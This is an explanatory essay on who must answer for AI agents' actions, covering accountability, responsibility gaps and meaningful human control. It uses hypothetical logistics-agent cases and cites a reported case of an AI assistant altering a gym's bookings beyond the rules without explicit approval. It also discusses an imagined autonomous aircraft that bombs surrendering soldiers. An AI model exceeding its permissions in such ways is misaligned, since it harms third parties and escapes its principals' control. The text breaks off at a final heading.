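# Human accountability for AI-enabled decisions

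## What it means to answer for an AI agent's act

Human accountability for AI-enabled decisions is the requirement that an identifiable person answer for what an AI system does on an organisation's behalf. Governments and armed forces have written versions of it into their policies. It draws on older ideas from law, moral philosophy and public administration about who owes an explanation when something goes wrong. The requirement has become harder to meet as organisations let AI systems act as well as advise. Such systems already operate in defence and critical infrastructure, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its cyber security counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

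### Agents, principals and boundaries

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from other uses of such a model by the loop they run in. The system plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions such as sending a message or changing a database entry, and feeds the results back to the model.

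Some software only recommends actions. A stock-control program may suggest buying 40 oil filters, but a clerk decides whether to order them. If the filters turn out to be useless, someone can ask the clerk about that decision. An AI agent sends the order itself, reads the seller's reply, and may change the quantity or try another seller before anyone checks. The last human decision may have come weeks earlier, when someone set the agent's goal, spending limit or permissions.

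Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" helps to hide the earlier human decisions behind an AI agent's act. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers after Kant use the word for a rational being that can give itself moral law, which Medsker and Virmani think no current AI system can do. When an agent deletes a company's live systems and the company cites the agent's "autonomous" behaviour, that explanation leaves out the people who designed the training, set the permissions and authorised the deployment.

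The harness can also halt the loop and wait for a person. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, a glossary for Australian government bodies, a human in the loop reviews the system's inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself, and intervenes when needed. An order that needs approval is not carried out until someone approves it, whereas a supervisor has to notice a bad order in time to stop it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

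An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Both terms have other meanings in other fields. In computer security, a principal is anything with its own verifiable identity, which is why the same guidance advises developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal". Political scientists call a minister the "agent" of parliament. Here, the principal is always a person or an organisation, and the agent is always software.

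A boundary is where one organisation's authority, rules or control over systems ends and another's begins. An organisational boundary separates the people a manager can give orders to from those the manager cannot. A legal boundary separates one legal person, such as a company, from another, and contracts, statutes and courts govern what passes between them. A technical boundary separates the systems an organisation can access, log and switch off from those it cannot. These boundaries can fall in different places. A supplier's AI agent running on a department's own servers is inside the department's technical boundary, but the supplier's staff take no orders from the department. Two branches of one ministry may share a minister and a legal identity but be unable to open each other's logs.

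### An order for the wrong part

In a hypothetical case, a defence force's logistics unit runs an agent that keeps a truck workshop stocked with spare parts. A contractor built the agent, and a logistics officer set its goal and spending limit. One night the stock of brake valves runs low, and the agent asks a supplier's sales agent for 200. The sales agent offers a valve whose part number differs by one letter. The logistics agent accepts, the supplier's warehouse ships the valves, and the payment goes through. The valves do not fit, and thirty trucks stand idle for a fortnight. A rural ambulance service that had been waiting for the same valve receives it a month late because the sales agent sold its stock to the defence force.

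Nearly everyone involved helped cause the outcome. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates several senses of "responsible" taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and causing is the loosest of them. Under the test it adopts, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that element. The confusing part number passes that test, as do the sales agent's offer, the logistics agent's acceptance, and the officer's decision to let an order of that size through without approval.

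Even finding the causes can be hard. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which several agents jointly approve payments or update records and the result is wrong. Each agent handled only part of the work, the logs are fragmentary, and investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice produced the error.

To hold a person morally responsible for an outcome they caused, Porter and colleagues also require control, meaning that the person could practically have chosen otherwise, and knowledge, meaning that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, they also require that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. An officer who tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect near-identical part numbers is a cause of the idle trucks but probably not to blame for them. An officer who saw two such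 mix-ups last month and changed nothing is more open to blame. Porter and colleagues allow that software can be a cause but assume that it can bear neither moral nor legal responsibility. No legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot choose to act differently.

Someone can owe an explanation before anyone knows whether they are at fault. Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates this with a damaged car. If I drive into your parked car, you may demand an explanation at once, but whether you may blame me depends on my reply. Perhaps I swerved to miss a child, or the steering failed even though I maintain the car conscientiously. Either reply averts blame while admitting that I did the damage, though a trivial reason for swerving would not avert blame. Duff calls having to explain "answerability" and being open to blame or conviction "liability". He holds that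 in ordinary moral life we must answer even for harm we do by faultless accident, and that a person who offers no adequate explanation is presumptively to blame.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It is close to Duff's answerability. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame.) But Duff's driver was at the wheel, while the logistics officer was asleep when software placed the order. The officer has to answer for the order because of what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. Much of the dispute over named persons is about whether holding a position is enough to make it fair that someone has to answer.

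Liability is a separate question. In its usual legal sense, it is a duty to compensate or exposure to punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongs, and Duff cites a water pollution offence that a person can commit without any reasonable chance of knowing it. For the valves, liability would depend largely on the contract between Defence and the supplier, and on whether the contractor sold Defence a defective product. The ambulance service has no contract with Defence or the contractor, and contractual duties rarely extend to third parties. To recover compensation from either, it would probably have to prove negligence, which means showing that someone owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty covers.

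### Accountability as a relation

The most useful account of what it means to answer for an act comes from public administration. Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that people used "accountability" for almost anything they liked in a government, even courteous service. To test whether an official was subject to accountability at all, he defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must tell the forum what he or she did and give reasons for it. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

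In the logistics case, the officer might be the actor and the unit's commander the forum. The officer reports what the agent ordered and under what authority. The commander asks why an order for 200 valves needed no approval. The commander then judges the officer's conduct, and may reprimand the officer, take away their control of the agent, or decide that they did nothing wrong.

Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some think reporting and debate suffice. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences, though not an actual penalty, because without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

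This definition excludes things that are often mistaken for accountability. If the logistics unit published its agent's complete log, that would be transparency, but no particular forum would have to examine the log and nobody would have to justify its contents. A spending limit or an off switch provides control over what the agent can do, without requiring anyone to explain anything. Under the heading "Accountability", the Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to build in logs, audit trails and tools for inspecting an agent's decisions. By Bovens's test, these supply the material for an account, but someone still has to give it. In the same guidance, the Directorate separately tells organisations to define legal accountability in their policies.

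A forum facing a large organisation also has to decide whom to call. Decisions pass through committees and across desks, people leave before their choices take effect, and outsiders find it especially difficult to work out who contributed what. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways round it:

- **Corporate:** treat the organisation as a single actor and let it answer as a whole.
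- **Hierarchical:** call the person at the top, who answers to the outside world and can then question subordinates.
- **Collective:** hold any member answerable for everything, which Bovens thinks is rarely defensible outside small bodies such as cabinets.
- **Individual:** judge each person by his or her own contribution.

A rule that one named person answers for an AI system most closely resembles the hierarchical approach and shares its chief advantage, which is that outsiders know whom to call to account. It is also open to Bovens's objection that the person in charge may be punished for what others did once the forum moves from asking questions to imposing penalties.

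### Inside the organisation and outside it

Within the logistics unit, getting an explanation is fairly simple. The commander can call for the logs, order the officer to account for the valves, and suspend the agent that afternoon. Bovens calls this vertical accountability, because the forum (here, the commander) has formal power over the actor (the officer).

The supplier cannot order anyone in Defence to explain anything, but it has a contract that identifies whom it dealt with and that it can enforce in court. The ambulance service has no authority over Defence and no contract with it. It sees only a late delivery and may not know that the logistics agent exists. If Defence explains itself to the ambulance service, it will do so mostly out of a sense of obligation, which Bovens classes as horizontal accountability.

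Reid and colleagues make the boundary the central variable in governing agents for much the same reason. An organisation fully controls a link between two of its own agents, contracts or platform terms can govern a link to another organisation's agent, and nothing may govern a link to an unknown agent on the open internet. They build three tiers of governance on these differences. They add that once an agent has committed an action across a boundary, its organisation cannot undo it alone. Defence can cancel an internal work order in seconds, but it needs the supplier's agreement or a lawsuit to get its money back for the valves.

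In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report of a similar small case. An AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The other customer had no evident way to hold the user to account, and could at best complain to the gym, which had not sent the assistant.

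### The claim that a person must answer

Many policies respond to this difficulty by requiring a person to answer for what the agent does. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires Australian government bodies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. It is part of a standard on AI agents that the agency announced in June 2026. The agency suggests that this accountability cover decisions an agent makes by itself over many steps, and that bodies also define accountability where outside systems or other parties' agents are involved. A separate criterion requires a human in or on the loop, which is a different job from being accountable. The person who approves the valve orders need not be the person who answers for them.

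Reid and colleagues write that, just as leaders answer for their teams, "a responsible party should be identifiable and answerable for each agent". This is slightly looser than the claim that a human being must be answerable, because a party could be an organisation. Bovens also allows organisations to be actors.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a research agenda for software agents that would give accounts to other agents and to people, and demand accounts in return. Progress on this agenda might let agents explain their own acts and question those of others. Making an agent face consequences is harder because, as Reid and colleagues point out, its identity is transient and it can't be dismissed or held liable.

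The full claim, then, is that for every act of an AI agent there should be a human whom the people affected can identify, who owes them or some forum an explanation, and who may face consequences. It does not imply that this person caused the harm, deserves blame or has to pay compensation. Someone could owe an explanation even where there is a responsibility gap, which occurs when a machine causes harm for which no one can fittingly bear responsibility. The claim also does not settle whom the ambulance service should approach about its valves, because two agents made that deal and each has its own principal.

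## Philosophical arguments for and against a responsibility gap

A defence force can name an officer as responsible for every AI agent it runs, but that doesn't settle whether the officer would deserve blame for what an agent does. Some philosophers think that AI creates responsibility gaps, in which nobody would deserve blame. Others reply that there is no gap, or that the gap does little damage.

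### The argument from knowledge and control

Andreas Matthias named the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals list what they will do in normal use. Whoever follows the manual takes over control of the machine and responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes neither the user nor the manufacturer is responsible. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

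Matthias then imagines a rover that learns by storing a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. It uses these records to choose its route. When this rover falls into a hole, the technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias makes the same point with a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

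Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not write the rules it acts on. The machine forms them from its surroundings, often while in use, and in a neural network nobody can simply read them off.
3. So the makers can neither predict nor control what the machine does in a particular situation.
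4. The machine's users often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
6. So for some harmful acts, nobody is responsible.

Matthias mostly leaves step 5 unstated. He adds that society cannot avoid the problem by refusing to use such machines, because no program simple enough for people to check could handle traffic control or automated diagnosis.

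The logistics agent in the valve case may learn nothing between orders, since its language model can stay fixed for months. Step 3 can still hold, because the agent's makers cannot predict how it will respond to every message a seller might send.

However, the argument depends heavily on the phrase "in a particular situation". A lift company may be unable to predict that a lift will strand someone on a given Tuesday but still know that learning lifts sometimes strand people. Matthias allows in a footnote that the company might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. He also says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, is no guarantee against error and so does not help to assign responsibility. That seems too quick, because people often deserve blame for risks they knew only as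 probabilities, as drunk drivers do. Matthias's argument shows at most that nobody is responsible for the particular act. Someone may still be responsible for having risked acts of that kind, and much of the later dispute depends on this distinction.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system correctly identified the soldiers as surrendering but bombed them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face that charge when an artificial intelligence is flying.

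The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. And if the system learns, it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but rejects it for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

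The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a proper object of blame and punishment, and Sparrow assumes that punishment has to involve suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or send electric shocks through its damage sensors, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. If the robot later turned out to be innocent, for instance, people would have to feel that they had wronged it and owed it recompense. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it into battle would defeat the purpose of robot armies, which is to keep soldiers out of danger, because its death would matter as a soldier's does. Someone who thinks that punishment exists only to deter could drop the requirement of suffering, but would then have to explain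 why reprogramming the robot should give a victim's family any satisfaction.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He argues that a just war requires someone to be able to take responsibility for each death, because killing people without that treats them like vermin, and because their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while, but Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for human approval.

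The argument depends on a strong notion of autonomy, and Sparrow takes no position on whether any machine has it. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons. If Medsker and Virmani are right that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, then by Sparrow's distinction an AI agent that surprises its owners today is still like artillery, and the officer who deploys it is responsible for it as a gunner is responsible for a stray shell.

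### Four gaps and a wish for punishment

Matthias and Sparrow mostly write about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI also threatens other kinds of responsibility, for reasons that have little to do with machine learning.

A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third trains the software on data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards and license the driver. Anyone involved might help cause an avoidable crash and still have a good excuse.

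This is a version of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. In a large organisation, twenty people may each have done something slightly wrong, yet no one's fault matches the size of the harm. Matthias's problem is different because the programmers did nothing wrong. Better evidence about who did what can help with the problem of many hands, but not with Matthias's.

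A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, because even the system's designers cannot fully explain its output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that ordinary relationships depend on such explanations, many of which have nothing to do with blame.

A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain their decisions to what Bovens calls a forum. Software has moved discretion from the case officers whom citizens used to meet to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for American state welfare systems who could not or would not explain their software's mistakes.

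The last of the four, the active responsibility gap, concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people do not recognise these duties, like a technology manager who believes that protecting her customers' privacy is somebody else's job. Others recognise them but lack the training or courage to act on them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention soldiers who know the law of war but use a new weapon illegally because their superiors press them to.

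In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher describes a different mismatch, between people's desire to punish and what anyone deserves. People who suffer harm, he argues, look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. He also argues that robots will cause more harm as they do more, and that the desire for retribution will go unmet because the robots will not deserve punishment and often their makers will not either. As evidence for this desire, he cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when it left them worse off, and others in which people chose punishments to fit the offender's blameworthiness even after saying they favoured deterrence.

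Danaher considers compensation a smaller problem than retribution, because insurance funds or strict liability (a duty to pay without proof of fault) can get money to victims. He thinks retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness by a programmer would not justify it. His gap is therefore wider than one that exists only when nobody was careless.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher concedes this but worries about what frustrated people will do, such as punishing a scapegoat or losing faith in the courts. He also notes that reformers who dislike retribution might welcome the gap as an opportunity. Scapegoating is the serious danger for a policy that names an accountable person in advance, because the policy gives frustrated people someone to blame.

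### Replies to the gap, and a death nobody could foresee

The critics' replies are easiest to judge against a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the logistics agent never buys the wrong valve. Its contractor tested it for a year, and the officer set a sensible spending limit and read its logs every week. One Saturday, the agent reserves the supplier's whole stock of brake valves to hold the price while it compares sellers. Nobody had ever heard of an agent doing this. The reservation is free and breaks no rule, and the agent releases the valves on Monday. But over the weekend, an ambulance that needs one of them stays off the road, and a patient dies waiting for another vehicle.

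Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such a case leaves a gap in responsibility. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises his argument as follows. If the harm traces back to a human, that human is responsible. If it does not, and the machine cannot properly be blamed, then nobody can, and it is a mistake to demand someone to blame. On this view, if the patient's family want a culprit, they are making the same mistake as if they wanted one after a rockfall.

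Tigard's point about blame is fair, but he agrees with Matthias that nobody is blameworthy for the death. They disagree about whether that leaves a responsibility gap. Tigard's argument also doesn't address the family's wish to know why an army's software was holding every brake valve in the district. More controversially, he suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and Christian List has compared certain AI systems to corporations and other group agents that can bear responsibility.

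In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) says a responsibility gap exists when a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate its risks and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could neither control the vehicle nor predict what it would do. So gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Believers in the gap would therefore have to identify conduct that is blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one, and Königs thinks they have not specified any.

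The case of the reserved valves supports his view. If the agent were an old-fashioned stock-control program with a bug that a year of careful testing had failed to reveal, the officer and the contractor would still be blameless. Due care excuses them in both cases, and the agent's autonomy adds nothing to the excuse, so the death looks like a familiar kind of accident.

Matthias can still defend a more modest claim. A bug in ordinary code sits in lines that a person wrote and another person could have found, so it is often fair to ask why nobody found it. A trained network may contain no such line, in which case more of the harm done by learning machines would count as accidental, even if each accident resembles older ones. Sparrow similarly accepts that there will always be some deaths in war for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical. How often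 careful people will be blameless for what their agents do is an empirical question that invented cases cannot settle.

Whether the death was unforeseeable can also be disputed. Although nobody could have predicted that the agent would reserve a supplier's entire stock over a weekend, anyone could have foreseen that it might do something odd and that somebody might suffer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci lean towards the broader description, arguing that a military commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians. This is persuasive for weapons, where one strange act can kill, but harsh on someone who deployed a parts-buying agent after a year in which its worst mistake was a wasted invoice. A careful person may accept more unpredictability from a system that can do less harm.

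Johannes Himmelreich also denies that gaps arise and, like Königs, stresses that people are to blame for using autonomous systems carelessly. Nobody was careless here, so that point does not help. His definition of a gap, which Königs quotes, is more useful. There is a gap if a very simple agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A human clerk who reserved every valve in the district might well have wondered who else needed one, and we might call her thoughtless if she did not. In that case there is a gap. If she had no reason to suspect a shortage, she would have an excuse and there would be no gap. Königs objects that the answer depends on which clerk one imagines, as it does in the valve case. Still, Himmelreich's definition captures something that Königs's leaves out, which is that people expect a clerk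 to notice other people's needs, and the software may never take them into account.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read them, accept that some harms by AI will have no culprit and argue that this is tolerable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people still build them. The technology must reduce risk overall and keep the risk to each individual as low as possible, and its makers must hold failures to the lowest rate they can technically achieve. If they do, an accident that is nobody's fault is sad, but it does not wrong anyone.

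On this view, the patient's death could be acceptable, provided that someone had counted ambulance patients among the people at risk. But a contractor might test an agent for a year and look only at harm to the army's trucks. The patients also gain nothing from cheaper army valves, and nobody asked them to share the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a related objection. The comparison with bridges assumes that AI has a settled standard of due care, as bridge engineering does, when people are still arguing over what that standard should be. They also distrust leaving the standard to engineers, and point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about proper care.

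Königs also argues that gaps would not matter much even if they existed. He rejects the claims that they would encourage harmful behaviour and that they would make the use of autonomous weapons unjust. He separates blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a duty to compensate someone for harm one has caused. In reply, Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Part of this dispute is about words. Königs says that if "gap" implied that somebody ought to be responsible, he would say that there are no gaps. Danaher, in his 2022 paper, goes further than either, arguing that some gaps can be welcome.

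After more than two decades of debate, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposed splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The critics have the stronger argument about blame, because proponents of the gap have shown that there will be harms for which nobody is culpable, but not that machine autonomy creates a new kind of excuse. Neither conclusion settles whom the patient's family may question.

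### Taking on responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that when nobody else is responsible for the acts of a military robot, a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to take responsibility for them. They call this "blank check" responsibility. On this view, a commander can, and must, accept in advance liability to blame and punishment for any harm that the autonomous weapons under her command may do.

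The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects this and defends a weaker claim. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), he starts from consent. Just by saying yes to an operation, a patient makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut. Kiener argues that, in a similar way, a person can acquire a moral duty to answer for the harm an AI system causes just by declaring that she will answer for the system. She can do this before or after the harm.

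Kiener is right to stop short of blame. An officer can promise to explain what her agent did and to pay for it, but that promise doesn't make her earlier supervision careless. If she has supervised the agent carefully for a year, makes her pledge on Friday, and the agent reserves the valves on Saturday, she has still been careful. The pledge does give her new duties, and she can be to blame for breaching those. If she refuses to explain, or throws away the logs, she wrongs the patient's family, though she is still not to blame for the death.

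Danaher sets out the case for a stronger rule, under which senior managers would have command responsibility for their companies' robots, as officers have for their troops. If the law announced this rule, managers would take more care. It would also be more appropriate to blame them when something went wrong, because they knew the terms when they entered the business. But Danaher also recalls the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and Yamashita allegedly did not know of the crimes. Many people think he did not deserve to be executed. A rule that strict punishes people who are not culpable, but a looser one may again leave nobody to punish.

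Kiener's later account, strict moral answerability, does not depend on a pledge. It is a moral counterpart to strict liability (Kiener, 2025). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, using the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. Instead, she can give the agent rules and values in advance, specify when it must stop and ask her, and then inspect its work and revise the rules. When the agent does harm, she has to answer for it whether or not she was at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

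On this account, the logistics officer must answer for the reserved valves because she set the agent's limits and could have added one on reservations, even though she had no reason to think of it. Her duty comes with her role. This suits organisations better than basing the duty on a pledge, because officers seldom volunteer to be accountable for software. They are assigned the job, and a pledge made under orders has little in common with consent.

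The account also limits whom an organisation can fairly name. An officer has had no real opportunity to take precautions if she took over the agent yesterday or if her contractor will not let her change its settings. Baum and colleagues distinguish people who perform the role from people who merely hold it on paper. Theories of meaningful human control address how much control a person needs before it is fair to call on them.

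A duty to answer does not by itself include a duty to repair the harm. The officer might offer to make amends without owing any compensation, or Defence might owe the family compensation under the law or under something like Königs's moral liability. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the programmers' companies should each take on responsibility for AI whose workings they cannot see. This suits cases where many people contributed to the harm, but it loses the convenience of having one person to hold responsible.

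### Compliance and the people harmed

Everyone in the case of the reserved valves followed the rules. Elke Schwarz thinks discussions of responsibility too often stop at whether people did so. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she complains that the debate on military AI now focuses on how to design responsible technology and translate legal requirements into each stage of a system's life. She considers these tasks important but says that what is lawful is not always ethical. "Responsibility" comes from Latin words meaning to pledge in return, and Schwarz takes it to imply a relation in which someone answers to the people affected and regards them as human beings rather than as data points. She thinks people should ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons comply with the law.

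Under this criticism, a rule that names an accountable person could give the people harmed somebody to address, or it could become a formality that an organisation meets by entering a name on a form. Schwarz offers no procedure for telling these apart, so an official who has to approve a system next week may find her advice hard to apply. But her objection exposes a weakness in several of the replies above, which assume that nothing more is owed once due care has been taken. The dead patient's family may reasonably want to hear from someone even after learning that every check was in order.

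### What naming a person can fix

Naming a person helps most with the public accountability gap, one of four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. One of their complaints is that citizens cannot work out whom to approach when data and decisions pass through many organisations. Publishing the name of an officer solves that problem. The officer can appear before an inquiry, say who authorised the agent and explain why reservations needed no approval, but only if the contractor gives her its test results and records. If the contract lets the firm keep them secret, she will not be able to answer the inquiry's questions.

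Naming someone beforehand also helps with active responsibility. An officer who knows she will have to account for the agent has a reason to ask difficult questions before it goes live, and she can no longer assume that asking them is someone else's job. But her appointment does not give her the training to judge the answers or the confidence to refuse a superior who wants the agent running soon. It may not lead the contractor's engineers to take more responsibility, and they could even become less careful once someone else has been named.

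Moral accountability is harder to restore. The officer can tell the family why she used an agent, what she told it to do and what she will change. But she may be unable to tell them why it reserved the whole stock, because a neural network's reasons, if it has any, may be impossible to recover. Part of what happened was also an exchange between two pieces of software. Guido Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that when a chatbot asserts or promises something, it creates commitments to a particular listener, and that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy does not settle who bears them. If he is right, naming the officer as accountable does not settle who owed what to whom when the logistics agent asked for the valves and the supplier's system agreed to hold them.

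Appointing a named officer does not close the culpability gap. If someone was careless, the officer can help an inquiry find that person, who may well not be the officer herself. If nobody was careless, as in the case of the reserved valves, her appointment does not make her blameworthy. Punishing her because hers was the only name on file would satisfy the wish for retribution that Danaher describes, even though she did nothing wrong.

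## How much control makes it fair to hold a person accountable

An officer needs more control over a decision to deserve blame for it than to owe an explanation, so how much control makes it fair to hold her accountable depends on whether the inquiry is meant to assign blame or obtain an explanation. One influential account of the control that blame requires comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners endorsed "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of it.

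### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an act only if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, may see every reason to run into the street and help a stranger but be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the way its users decide, so the system has to respond to reasons too.

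They call this first condition tracking. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change when the relevant reasons or facts changed. Good results do not prove that a system does this. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

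The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them, or react morally in some other way, for what the system does. They need not be close to the act. A commander who planned an attack hours earlier can qualify, while an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on may not.

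A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having started to drink. Van den Hoven similarly argues that pilots should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should make that check feasible.

### Approval without understanding

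Suppose the logistics officer approves every order her agent proposes without knowing how it matches parts. Her screen shows 200 brake valves, an approved supplier and a price within budget, so she approves the order. The agent matches parts by comparing descriptions and prices, which works for most parts. But it would have proposed these valves whether or not they fitted the trucks, so it fails the tracking condition. Her approval does not correct this failure, because nothing on the screen would have led her to refuse.

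Tracing also fails if one person knows how the system goes wrong and another feels responsible for what it does. The contractor's engineers may know that the agent confuses similar part numbers but assume the officer checks them. The officer knows she will have to answer for the orders but assumes the agent checks the part numbers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same arrangement between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

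Her responsibility depends partly on whether she could have learned how the agent behaved. If the test report was in her inbox, she could have understood the agent, and her failure to read the report counts against her. If the contractor refused to release the report and she signed for the agent anyway, her responsibility comes from her decision to sign. If her commander ordered her to start on Monday regardless, much of the responsibility is the commander's.

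Neither condition specifies whose reasons the agent has to track. When the agent reserved every brake valve in the district, it followed the officer's wish to hold the price but took no account of ambulance patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war meets both conditions and is therefore culpable.

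In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the framework about which reasons a system must track. As Baum and colleagues describe his view, it must track the reasons that actually count for or against an act, which may differ from those that motivate its user. The patients' needs would then count, and the agent that reserved the valves would fail this requirement. But a patient's need may be a reason for everyone, and if so, tracking it doesn't identify any particular person as responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that roles connect reasons to particular people, as when a research leader has to protect unpublished work because of her position. Someone would therefore have to decide whether the logistics officer's job includes considering the supplier's other customers.

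### The Accountability Horizon

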